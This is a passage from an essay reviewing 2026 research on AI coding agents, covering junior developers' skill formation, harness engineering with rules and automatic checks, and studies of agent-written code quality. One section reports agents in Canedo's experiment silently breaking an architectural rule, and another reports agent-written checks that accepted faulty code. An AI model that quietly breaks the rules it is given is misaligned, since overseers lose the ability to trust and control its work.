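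Professionals also report learning from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% of the answers described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers said they had also picked up new skills. A developer who would never have tried Trio without an assistant may learn something from using one, even if less than by struggling alone. Shen and Tamkin's trial couldn't detect this benefit, because everybody in it had to use Trio. The survey couldn't test whether developers had learned as much as they thought.

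None of this shows that AI is reducing skill across the profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show their output rather than their learning.

### A semester of giving up and regaining judgement

Short experiments can't show how someone stops understanding a system over several months. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied this in a third-year software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada in autumn 2025. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI, expecting it to take over routine coding and leave more time for design.

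The project had two phases. In the first, teams had two weeks to design the system and two to build it. In the second, they reworked their code, addressed at least three items of technical debt and added new features. The researchers surveyed the 43 students in the study at the start and after each phase, then held four 90-minute focus groups with members of eight of the 16 teams.

Most students began the course confident in their programming, but 20 of the 43 had never done web development. They had to learn an unfamiliar language and tools while making large design decisions quickly. One student called AI "the only glue" that let the class make progress.

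The students usually denied that AI had made their architectural decisions, saying they had used it for research and decided for themselves. But one student described asking AI which files the application's server side needed and what to put in them. The answer largely determines how the system divides into parts and how those parts communicate. The students may not have recognised such choices as architectural decisions. Cassee and colleagues don't think they were hiding anything.

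The students then lost the ability to judge the code, because they didn't understand it. Asked what they did when they couldn't check an answer, one student said they would try to keep going and another said "Cross your fingers", while four others nodded. Another student said that when AI just completes a task, you don't see the problems with its design.

When something eventually broke, students pasted in the error, applied the suggested fix, got a different error and couldn't tell whether they were any closer to a solution. Some asked a second AI model to check the first. For one student, the second model found the fault at once, which got the program working even though the student hadn't been able to work out the problem. For another, the second model gave much the same answers as the first. Each time students got stuck, they became more dependent on AI to fix the problem.

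The students also described feeling ashamed, frustrated and detached from the work. One called four months of prompting "pointless", and others said the project didn't feel like theirs. Cassee and colleagues think these feelings helped keep the cycle going, because people who don't care about a system have little reason to make the effort to understand it.

Some students never lost control. One had used the same language and tools in a work placement, reviewed all the code that AI wrote and could debug it. Others regained control partway through, after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and gave a lecture and a practical class on working with AI. One team accepted everything AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching a tutorial on its framework, and only afterwards concluded that AI was handling the framework badly.

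Students who kept or regained their judgement made AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote code, started new conversations when it went wrong, and asked it to explain what each part did. These habits depended on knowing enough to recognise a bad plan. They also didn't always reduce reliance on AI. One student felt more in control but still used it heavily because there was so much code to write.

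The study is better at describing how people lose judgement than at establishing why or how often. Every student but one used AI, so there was no real comparison group, and Cassee and colleagues accept that a large, open-ended project may have overwhelmed students even without AI. They didn't count how many students gave up their judgement. "Surrender" is the researchers' interpretation, which they never checked with the students, and some of the same students described both losing and keeping control. The researchers didn't test what the students understood. The students were recalling events in front of their teammates, and teams with serious conflicts were left out.

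It is also hard to say what helped, because the easier deadlines, the teaching and the students' growing experience came at about the same time. Cassee and colleagues argue that junior developers face similar conditions: unfamiliar tools, deadlines they don't control, and employers who expect them to use AI. That is plausible, but a study of students can't show that professionals respond the same way.

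Its multiple-choice questions missed most of the problems that came out in conversation and written comments, which should worry companies that rely on staff surveys. Nearly all the students answered that AI had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The only sign of trouble in their answers was that, after each phase, about 15 students disagreed that AI had helped them learn architecture.

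### Forgetting, boundaries and explanations

People forget their own code too. A programmer returning to something they wrote two years ago may need a day to work out what it does, and Naur's compiler shows that teams were losing the theory of their programs long before agents existed. So it would be unfair to compare an agent's user with a developer who remembers everything. But the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment answered questions minutes after finishing their code, too soon for ordinary forgetting to explain much. Someone who once chose the queue for a reason will also probably recover that reason faster than someone who never had one.

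A developer does not need to understand how every part works. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a programmer's notes on Naur's paper, mentions using many libraries without knowing how they work inside, because somebody else maintains them. If an agent writes a self-contained function that calculates postage, the developer can check its results and ignore how it produces them.

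This is a good reply when the consequences stay within the boundary. The developer still has to know what each part must do for the others, and which failures can cross the boundary. The shop can ignore most of its queue's internal code, but it has to know whether the queue can run the same job twice. Unlike the programmer who uses libraries, the shop is also responsible for maintaining the code that its agent wrote.

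The most important reply is that agents can explain code on request. Naur thought that rebuilding a program's theory was so difficult and frustrating that a new team should usually start again. An agent can search a large program in minutes, trace what happens to an order and answer follow-up questions for as long as the developer likes. That makes cognitive debt much easier to reduce, but it also gives developers a reason to put off doing so until they have to fix a fault or make a change.

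Developers may not need to understand everything about a system before changing it. Cassee and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten advanced students had three hours to modify unfamiliar code. Some of those using ChatGPT completed the task with only a moderate understanding of the system, while students with a similar understanding but no ChatGPT did not complete it.

An agent can work out what the code does, but if nobody recorded why the team chose it, the agent can only suggest a likely reason. The agent may also be wrong, as Claude was about the crash in Trail of Bits' plagiarism detector, and a person who needs the agent's explanation will struggle to spot the error.

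The evidence on whether explanations help people learn is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the five people who had AI write code and also asked questions about it scored well. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, among the lowest scores. Both groups are too small to settle the question. Perhaps it matters whether someone asks about something specific that puzzles them or just requests a summary.

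### How junior developers learn judgement

Most of these replies hold only if the developer knows what to ask and can recognise a poor answer. Senior developers learned this partly by writing code, breaking it and having someone more experienced explain what went wrong. Supervised practice of this kind is also central to Michael Davis's account of engineering judgement.

Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a June 2026 retreat for senior technologists in Engelberg, Switzerland, where what it calls an "apprenticeship crisis" came up independently in several sessions. If senior engineers work only with agents, juniors lose the practical way to develop judgement, taste and a sense of what goes wrong in live systems. Most participants agreed that developers who use agents need to know what good software looks like. That explains why senior engineers do well with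 agents, and makes it more serious if juniors can't become senior. These claims come from discussions among experienced people, not from measurements, and juniors presumably weren't there.

Most of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, researching and making mistakes. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture.

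Having juniors ask an agent first could be an improvement, because seniors spend less time answering questions about syntax and the remaining conversations concern things the agent can't find in the code. But a junior who asks a senior how to retry a failed email may also learn about duplicates, which they didn't know to ask about. If the agent answers first, that conversation never happens. Some juniors protect themselves with rules, such as never using a function until they understand the reason for it. One who did this had been in the job for a year and another for four months, so the habit doesn't seem to require long experience.

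Another suggestion is to train juniors in the work that remains, such as writing precise specifications for agents. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that this can't replace writing code, because someone who can't read, write and debug code can't specify correct behaviour precisely enough. To specify what should happen when the mail provider's confirmation gets lost, a junior has to know that confirmations can get lost. They could learn this from a book or an agent, but Bainbridge thought that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it.

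*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes another risk, that early-career workers may stop seeing the point of learning. It cites a diary study of young professionals in which using ChatGPT weakened their sense of ownership and challenge. A student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked why they should learn to build something that AI could build for them. That may be a reasonable question if agents become good enough. Until then, companies need people who can catch an agent's mistakes, and a junior can't know in advance which skills that will require.

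The remedies so far mostly involve slowing down. Thoughtworks suggests that teams work on the same code together and stop at set points to check what they have learned. Cassee and colleagues would consider keeping AI from students until they know the tools a project uses. At the shop, a senior developer could ask a junior to sketch how they would send the emails before looking at the agent's design. The sketch might be worse, but the junior could compare it with the agent's queue and would have a reason to ask why the two differ.

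## Engineering judgement exercised through rules and automatic checks

Engineers who sketch designs first and stop to study the code lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Some engineers instead leave the code unread and put their judgement into a harness, meaning the instructions, rules, tests and automatic checks around a coding agent. A rule they add once can apply to every later change, including the many that nobody has time to look at.

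*Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the term "harness engineering" to February 2026, when Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing. In the broadest sense, a harness is everything in an agent except the language model, so part of it comes with the product. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) focuses on the outer part, which teams build for their own software. It divides this part into guides, such as a file of team conventions, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, such as tests, which check the result so that the agent can correct itself. Some sensors are ordinary programs that give the same answer every time. Others are language models, which are slower and less predictable but can assess things that ordinary programs can't.

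### Twelve weeks without reading the code

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (James Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for working this way. One of its authors, a professor of software engineering, spent 12 weeks in spring 2026 building a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. US rules gave large public universities until April 2026 to make these documents accessible, and lecturers at the authors' university were fixing their slides by hand.

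Some of the fixes are mechanical, such as correcting colour contrast. Others depend on meaning, such as describing a diagram for someone who can't see it. The system also had to record the accessibility requirement behind each change, so the engineer couldn't simply hand whole documents to a language model.

He set the goals, acceptance criteria and architectural direction, and decided what to release. Claude wrote the code, and he communicated with Claude only through a chat window. He inspected almost none of the code, to test whether quality would hold up without continuous inspection.

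The product grew to 420,000 lines of code, with nearly three times as much supporting material: 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tooling. This included 577 project-specific checks that examine code without running it. The repository recorded 18,662 saved changes, or more than 200 a day. The project cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the engineer's salary. The finished system processes one of his slide decks in about a minute for about a dollar. Its output either passes accessibility checks or does much better on them than the original.

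### From failure to rule

The engineer wrote 88 field notes during the project, and Davis and colleagues compared them with the repository's history. Of these, 72 were about engineering, mostly about adding checks (35) or changing the architecture (20). The notes describe a loop that he went through again and again:

1. Agents produce changes quickly, so a weakness in the design soon causes visible failures.
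2. The engineer decides whether a failure is local, meaning a defect to fix where it occurred, or structural, meaning that the design lacks a rule or concept and the same kind of failure will recur.
3. If it is structural, he changes the architecture so that agents can't make the mistake, or adds a check that catches it.
4. Later agents work within tighter limits, until a new kind of failure appears.

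Suppose a customer of the online shop complains about getting the same shipping email twice. A developer who considers the failure local has the agent write code to record which shipping emails the shop has sent. But receipts and refund notices go through the same mail provider and can fail in the same way, which suggests a structural problem. The developer could route all outgoing messages through one module that blocks duplicates, and add a check that rejects any other code that contacts the provider. An agent that adds stock alerts a year later will have to use the module, even if nobody remembers the complaint.

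The second step takes the most judgement, because no rule determines whether one duplicate email is an accident or a design flaw. An engineer who treats every accident as a design flaw will fill the harness with unnecessary checks, and one who makes the opposite error will keep fixing the same problem. Some failures in the case needed several remedies. The engineer ended up with 14 overlapping safeguards for common problems between the agent that handed out work and its sub-agents.

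The engineer also wrote some rules in advance, including checks based on the accessibility standard. Davis and colleagues argue that such rules are necessary but can't be enough, because engineers discover many of the rules they need only when agents make plausible mistakes. He later applied what he had learned to two smaller projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. Early progress was faster, but new kinds of failure still appeared.

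### The component catalogue

At first the engineer had agents check other agents' work. He wrote down the system's structural rules, such as which components could cross which boundaries, and had a crew of agents audit the code against them. When the code grew too large for one agent to take in at once, he divided it into zones and had the crew audit each zone separately. The audits were expensive and their results varied from run to run. Meanwhile, the code drifted from its intended structure.

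The engineer decided that the real problem was how he had represented the architecture, although better auditors might have helped. He had not recorded the architecture in any lasting form that a program could use, so he built a typed component catalogue. Each zone's entry has set fields for its folders, the kind of boundary around it and the checks that apply there. At the shop, the email entry might list the email folder, the rule that other code may use it only through one function, and the check that rejects direct contact with the mail provider.

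The auditing agents first used the catalogue to decide what to examine. The engineer then replaced them, zone by zone, with ordinary programs that used the catalogue to enforce the rules. Unlike the agents, these programs give the same result every time they check the same code.

Agents were also breaking rules that nobody had told them about, then spending time on repairs. To help with this, the engineer had software look up which files a planned change would touch and add the catalogue's rules for those files to the agent's instructions before the agent started.

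### Which decisions pass the test

The table applies the three-part test of engineering judgement to four of the engineer's decisions. Davis and colleagues suggest what evidence would show that the last decision was wrong. For the other three, that evidence is inferred from the reasons the engineer gave.

| Decision | Technical reason | Rejected alternative | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
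| Enforce structure with a catalogue and ordinary programs | Audits by agents were costly and inconsistent | More audits, zone by zone | The structure keeps drifting in zones that have checks |
| Check documents against the accessibility standard itself | Existing checkers ignored much of what the standard requires | Relying on those checkers | Documents pass the new checks but lose their meaning |
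| Give agents the relevant rules before they edit | Agents wasted time breaking rules and repairing the damage | Letting later checks catch the mistakes | Agents break the same rules just as often |
| Leave the code unread | Reading it would limit how fast agents could work | Reviewing every change | More faults reach users as agents write more code |

The engineer passes on all four. The second decision is especially convincing because someone who only wanted a pass would have been satisfied with the existing checkers, even though users had reported documents that passed them but no longer conveyed the same meaning.

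This is a counterexample to the argument that a developer who accepts unread code is only a manager. The engineer accountable for the system made its main structural decisions for technical reasons, without reading the code that carried them out. In terms of Michael Davis's bridge example, he never crawled among the girders. He learned how his system behaved by studying its failures, which told him much less about the parts that hadn't failed yet.

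### What remains unseen

The engineer accepted work that produced no sign of failure. He didn't read the 420,000 lines of code, so he can't have weighed the alternatives for most of the local design choices in them, and he may have accepted some architectural choices without weighing them either. At the shop, for example, waiting emails are kept in memory, and the developer might not learn this until a restart loses some. Davis and colleagues don't estimate how many such choices their system contains.

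According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, automatic checks reliably catch duplicated code, missing tests and departures from the planned structure. But neither these checks nor reviews by language models reliably catch a misdiagnosed fault, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. No check can show that software is correct if nobody clearly specified what it should do.

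Agents also have to make decisions when a rule gets in the way of a feature. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a small task-management program whose parts weren't allowed to call one another directly. When someone commented on a task, the program had to notify the person responsible for that task, but the comment service had no direct way to find out who that was. In the better solutions, the code that received web requests passed the information along. In others, the agents improvised workarounds or silently broke the rule. Whoever wrote the rules had exercised judgement about the whole system, but the agents still had to decide how to design this part.

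The person directing the agent may not have seen the checks either. In the 12-week case, Claude wrote them along with everything else. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write such checks well, giving four coding agents 291 individual requirements from real Python projects, along with code that met them. To succeed, an agent's check had to reject a version of the code that broke the requirement and accept versions that met it in other ways. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks. Many of the failed checks enforced details that weren't in the requirement, apparently because the agents had modelled them on the code they were shown.

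The researchers repeated 100 of the tasks, this time showing the agents the faulty code. The agents didn't know whether the code was right, and they were told to follow the requirement if the code conflicted with it. Success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 52% to 21%, and some of its checks accepted the faulty code and rejected the correct code. So if an agent at the shop overlooks duplicate emails and then writes its own checks, it may well leave them out of the checks too.

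The tasks were harder than average because Zhong and colleagues used only faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and stronger models have come out since. The engineer in the 12-week case could also revise a check whenever a failure showed it was inadequate. Still, an engineer who doesn't read the checks should at least try them on code known to be wrong.

### How far the case can be generalised

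Davis and colleagues studied one person on one project. Nobody built the same system while reviewing the code, so we can't tell whether review would have produced a better system or how much longer it would have taken. The person studied is also an author, and he led the classification of his own notes. A co-author independently classified ten of them and mostly agreed with him, but that doesn't show that he recorded the right events or explained them correctly.

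The evidence about quality is also partly circular. In one episode, agents converted about 100,000 lines of the website's code to another programming language in two days, "with no defects observed under the project's checks". That is impressive if the checks are good, but the paper reports no independent inspection of the code or the checks. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the system will be easy to maintain.

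The engineer had sixteen years of professional experience, five as a software engineer, five as a doctoral student and six as a professor. He had written about 100,000 lines of code before generative AI. He could presumably recognise a structural failure because he had seen many failures in code he knew well. A junior developer using the same harness might miss it. He was also free to change any part of the system. Davis and colleagues expect that where several teams share control, developers will often patch failures locally because they can't change the shared rules. The paper also reports that the engineer's obsessive use of the tools harmed his relationships and caused physical strain.

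*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, where three engineers, later seven, had Codex build an internal product of about a million lines in five months. Nobody wrote code by hand, and human review was optional. The engineers divided each business area into fixed layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks, also written by Codex, enforced this. Agents could make their own choices within those limits. For example, the team required them to validate incoming data but didn't specify which library to use.

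At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down the principles behind the cleanup and had agents regularly search for code that departed from them. When written guidance wasn't enough, they turned it into an automatic check. This is essentially the same loop, so the method is less likely to depend on one unusual professor. But the evidence is a company's account of using its own product, again with no comparison group. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a system written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

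### Who did the architecture?

Van Heesch and colleagues report a wider range of views about what people should keep for themselves, drawn from a 90-minute discussion at EuroPLoP in Irsee, Germany, in July 2026. The researchers based their questions on three earlier interviews with practitioners. Of the 22 participants, 19 spoke. Among the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, twelve held academic posts and six worked in industry, with a median of 14 years in software development and five in architecture. The participants were interested enough in design to attend a conference about it, and five of them used AI only occasionally, so the results are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

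The group broadly agreed that people should still make architectural decisions, remain accountable and write the rules that constrain agents. Participants were happy for AI to suggest and compare options, but they thought that how to divide up a system depends on the company's strategy and the team's skills, which an agent has no information about. They were less concerned about how each part worked internally. One participant thought people could remain responsible for a component without knowing how it worked, provided it was self-contained and its properties could be measured from outside.

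In the two projects without code review, agents wrote the code that enforced the rules, so these projects fit this division only if writing a rule means deciding what it should require. Agents may come to share in those decisions too. Davis and colleagues mention in a footnote that Claude offered no structural remedies at first, but began suggesting plausible ones once the codebase contained enough examples.

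One focus group participant said that people who build software just by describing it skip architecture, but that the harness includes it: "So whoever did the harness, did the architecture." On this view, when someone asks an app-building tool for a to-do list, the people who made the tool, not the user, have designed the app's structure.

The remark is right about the decisions that a harness settles. If the shop's harness sends every message through one module, its builder made that choice for every developer who uses it. But if the harness doesn't specify how long to keep retrying, the agent will decide. And someone who built a harness for thousands of customers never considered how often this shop's mail provider fails. So a developer who relies on another person's harness still has to judge whether it suits the system they are building.

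A harness is hard to judge. "Nobody even knows how to do quality assurance of that asset", one participant said. People currently judge it by the software it helps produce, but van Heesch and colleagues point out that good software might only mean that the task was easy or the model was capable. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* raises a similar problem with checks that never find anything, since the code may be excellent or the check may be useless.

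Conventional tests can miss changes in how well a coding agent performs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent. The releases passed their automated tests, but the share of tasks that the agent solved changed substantially. To find out whether a new rule has helped, a team would have to run the agent on a set of realistic tasks before and after adding the rule.

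### Rules that the code already breaks

It is easier to measure whether a project's code obeys its written rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, by Ghimire and Damian, measured this for the instruction files written for agents in 3,346 open-source projects. The researchers estimate that only 2.2% of the 41,090 statements in them about where files and folders were located were wrong.

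Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 184 such rules that could be checked automatically, and confirmed that the code was already breaking 33 of them (18%) when they were written. The true share is probably higher, because when they looked more closely at 40 of the rules that had seemed to hold, they found violations of five. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project, for example, told agents not to use a particular data-handling library in its business code, which already used it in 107 places.

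Many of these rules describe the architecture a team wants, often because the team is partway through replacing something. A colleague would probably know that, but an agent gets the rule along with 107 examples of code that breaks it. Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Teams could also find conflicts between a new rule and the existing code by running the rule as a check on the day they write it.

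Once the rules were in place, people and agents rarely added violations. Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in only 14 of 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered. The rate was higher for changes made with agents (0.29%) than for others (0.16%), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

The wording of a rule may matter less than its content, at least for strong models. Canedo gave six models the same architecture in five formats, from ordinary prose to precise programming notation. Average scores for the resulting software differed between formats by less than one point out of ten for the two strongest models, and by as much as 2.4 points for the weaker ones.

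Rules, like decision records, need stated reasons so that later developers can tell when a rule has stopped being useful. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents had no stated reason.

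## Effects on code quality

The engineer in the 12-week case had no version of his system built with ordinary code review to compare with the one his agents wrote. Other researchers have compared hundreds of projects and thousands of changes, but their results seem to conflict, partly because they use "quality" to mean four different things.

| Meaning | Example at the online shop | What researchers usually count |
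|---|---|---|
| Defects | A customer gets the same email twice | Bug fixes, or patterns in the code that often go with a fault |
| Complexity of functions | The function that sends the email has conditions nested five deep | Branches and nesting, scored by a program |
| Soundness of the architecture | The order code and the email code each depend on the other | Tangled dependencies between parts |
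| Cost of later change | Adding refund notices takes a week instead of a day | Withdrawn changes, or success at a follow-up task |

A system can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. For example, a function can be short and readable but send duplicate emails, and convoluted code can work correctly for years.

### Defects

The evidence on defects is mostly indirect. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people in the same 100 open-source projects. The agents were Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor, in versions from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier. The researchers followed each file for at least six months, until the end of January 2026. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later changes to the agent-written files and 16.8% of later changes to the human-written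 files. That is about 0.36 fixes per agent-written file and 0.56 per human-written file.

Fewer fixes could mean fewer bugs. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may have avoided changing code they found hard to understand, or that some files may not have been in active use. People may also have given agents the easier files to write.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the code added in pull requests for patterns associated with security holes, such as passwords written directly into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those written by people. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, but its pull requests were far longer than those from other agents or people, so they were more likely to contain a pattern. The patterns are only warning signs, and nobody checked whether an attacker could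 exploit them.

The evidence is more mixed at one company that switched almost entirely to agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, mostly in the period of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researchers estimate that pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, but that those fixing bugs rose 2.6-fold.

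The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired faults in the new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time for. They found that in the two weeks after their AI-written code was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

None of these three research teams had records of outages or user-reported faults. If an agent's code at the shop sent duplicate emails, their figures would include the fault only after somebody had noticed and fixed it.

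### Complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that started using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months, up to August 2025. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect both groups, but it can't rule out that the adopters also changed in some other way when they took up Cursor.

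The study measured the code with SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it. Its warnings flag possible bugs, security problems and code that will be hard to maintain. Its complexity score estimates how hard the code is to follow. After adoption, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41% relative to the comparison group, and both stayed up. Projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months.

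The 41% increase is in the total complexity of a codebase, and adding a hundred simple functions raises that total even if none of them is hard to read. In a second model, which adjusted for the previous month's complexity and the codebase's growth, the increase in complexity linked to Cursor was about 9%, and warnings didn't rise significantly. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for this model's complexity increase, but its table supports 9%.) Much of the 41% increase therefore seems to come from having more code. The 9% is better evidence that the code was more convoluted, though it doesn't measure individual functions either.

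*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most of the projects adopted the agents in mid-2025, and the data run to November of that year. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, warnings rose 18%, complexity 35% and lines added 77%. In 117 projects that had already used AI-assisted editors, complexity rose 43%, although the amount of code added hardly changed. Warnings rose 19% in this second group, but the increase could be due to chance because the group was so small.

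Agents may not have caused all of the 43%, though it looks like the strongest sign that they write more complicated code, since growth can't easily explain it. Complexity in those projects was already higher than in the comparison group two months before the first pull request from an agent, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. Agents can't have caused that part of the gap, and whatever did may have kept raising complexity afterwards.

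### Architecture

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tracked four structural flaws in 151 open-source Java projects, using monthly snapshots from six months before adoption of an agent to six months after. Of these projects, 74 showed signs of using an agent, most often Claude Code, and 77 similar ones didn't. The first flaw is a dependency loop. For example, if an online shop's order code calls the email code, and the email code calls back to look up the customer's address, developers can no longer change or test either one alone. The other three are parts that too many others depend on and that depend on many others themselves, oversized parts, and parts that rely on less stable ones.

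Relative to the comparison projects, the number of flaws rose by 1.1%. If agents made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 82% of the time (p = 0.82). The volume of code rose by 12.8%, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003).

The number of flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% or 13%, depending on how the study's model handles very small densities. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because density can fall as a codebase grows even when the number of flaws rises. For example, a project might have 100 flaws in 50,000 lines, or 2.0 per thousand, and six months later have 101 flaws in 56,400 lines, or about 1.8 per thousand. The density has fallen by about a tenth, but the developers have one more flaw to deal with.

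The projects grew without gaining flaws in proportion, which is still mildly good news. But the data are compatible with anything from 8% fewer flaws to 11% more, and an 11% rise would nearly match the growth in code. Almost all the flaws counted were also loops, with an average of 333 per project against fewer than ten of any other kind, so the count is weak evidence about other kinds of flaw.

Six months may be too short to see architectural damage, especially in established projects. The projects studied were more than six years old on average. People had settled their main structure long before, and an agent adding a feature could mostly follow it. Bad structural choices also do little harm until other code depends on them, as with the shop's queue. The density of flaws was still falling after six months, and Larsen and Moghaddam want longer studies to see whether it eventually rises.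 They also recommend studying new projects, where agents can influence the structure from the start.

Their tool is also limited because it examines only which parts depend on which. The shop's in-memory queue could get a perfect score and still lose every waiting email when the server restarts.

The findings on complexity and architecture may both be right. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents write more complicated code inside each part of a program but respect the boundaries between parts, though they haven't tested this. Better models won't necessarily improve complexity or architecture. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, even when given detailed prompts.

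### The cost of later change

The most direct way to measure how hard code will be to change later is to have someone new change it. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study involving the code-analysis company CodeScene, did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant such as Copilot or Cursor. Others, who had not seen the code before, then extended it without AI. The study found no consistent difference in how easily they could extend code written with an assistant and code written without one. However, the assistants were mid-2025 versions at the latest, and adding one feature to an existing application leaves little room for architectural mistakes.

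Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a comparable test in which agents made the later change. They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, most of them based on real projects, deleted the contents of the relevant functions in each, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour without already solving the next task. An agent then attempted the next task twice, once starting from the agent-written version and once from the human original.

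The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all several releases old by December 2026. In 12 of the 16 comparisons across four benchmarks, agents solved fewer tasks when building on agents' code than on human code. They solved more in three and the same number in one. The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7, which solved 45.2% of one set of tasks on human code and 32.0% on agent code. Each agent tried each task only once per version, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

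The usual measures of complexity didn't explain why agents succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The clearest sign in the code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors. Suppose a function at the shop looks up a customer's email address. If there isn't one, the human version stops with an error and the agent's version returns a blank, though both pass today's tests. With the agent's version, a later feature that relies on the error will send nothing, without alerting anyone. Patel and colleagues had another model examine failures where the agent's code differed in this way. It traced about a fifth of them to the difference, and the rest remain unexplained.

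The experiment also left the agents very little to design, because each function kept the name, inputs and location that people had chosen for it. The result suggests that agents' code can be harder to build on even when the agents only fill in a human design.

Reverts are a cruder measure. A revert withdraws a merged change, usually because something went wrong. Kraishan's study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 written by people, and tracks reverts for 90 days after each merge.

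| Author | Median lines changed | Share reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Those two agents differ from each other much more than agents as a group differ from people, so a claim about "AI code" in general may not hold for the product a team uses.

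These percentages are rough. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the message on a later change to its most-edited file suggested a revert, so some of the reverts may have undone other people's work on the same file. Codex may also have worked on easier tasks or in different projects. Only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human pull requests.

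Kraishan also reports that Claude Code's changes needed the least follow-up for their size, with a median of 0.5 later edits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people's changes. This measure has the same problem as flaw density. Claude Code's pull requests were nearly ten times as long as people's, so dividing by length would make them look better even if each one needed just as many later edits.

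At the company that set out to double its output, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts didn't rise, and if anything fell slightly. But because developers merged so much more, the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level.

He and colleagues regard the steady revert share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that it does not measure defects, outages or maintainability. A team can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and people at the company were reviewing changes less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

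### Does clean code matter to agents?

Programmers keep code tidy largely because people have to read it, and people read slowly, forget what they have read and change jobs. An agent can read a tangled function in seconds, so one might argue that a team whose agents do all the maintenance should stop putting effort into keeping code tidy.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, May 2026) tested part of this argument on six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behaviour, but one had far more SonarQube warnings. Agents created three of the pairs by making clean code worse, copying logic into several places or merging small functions into large ones, and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in total.

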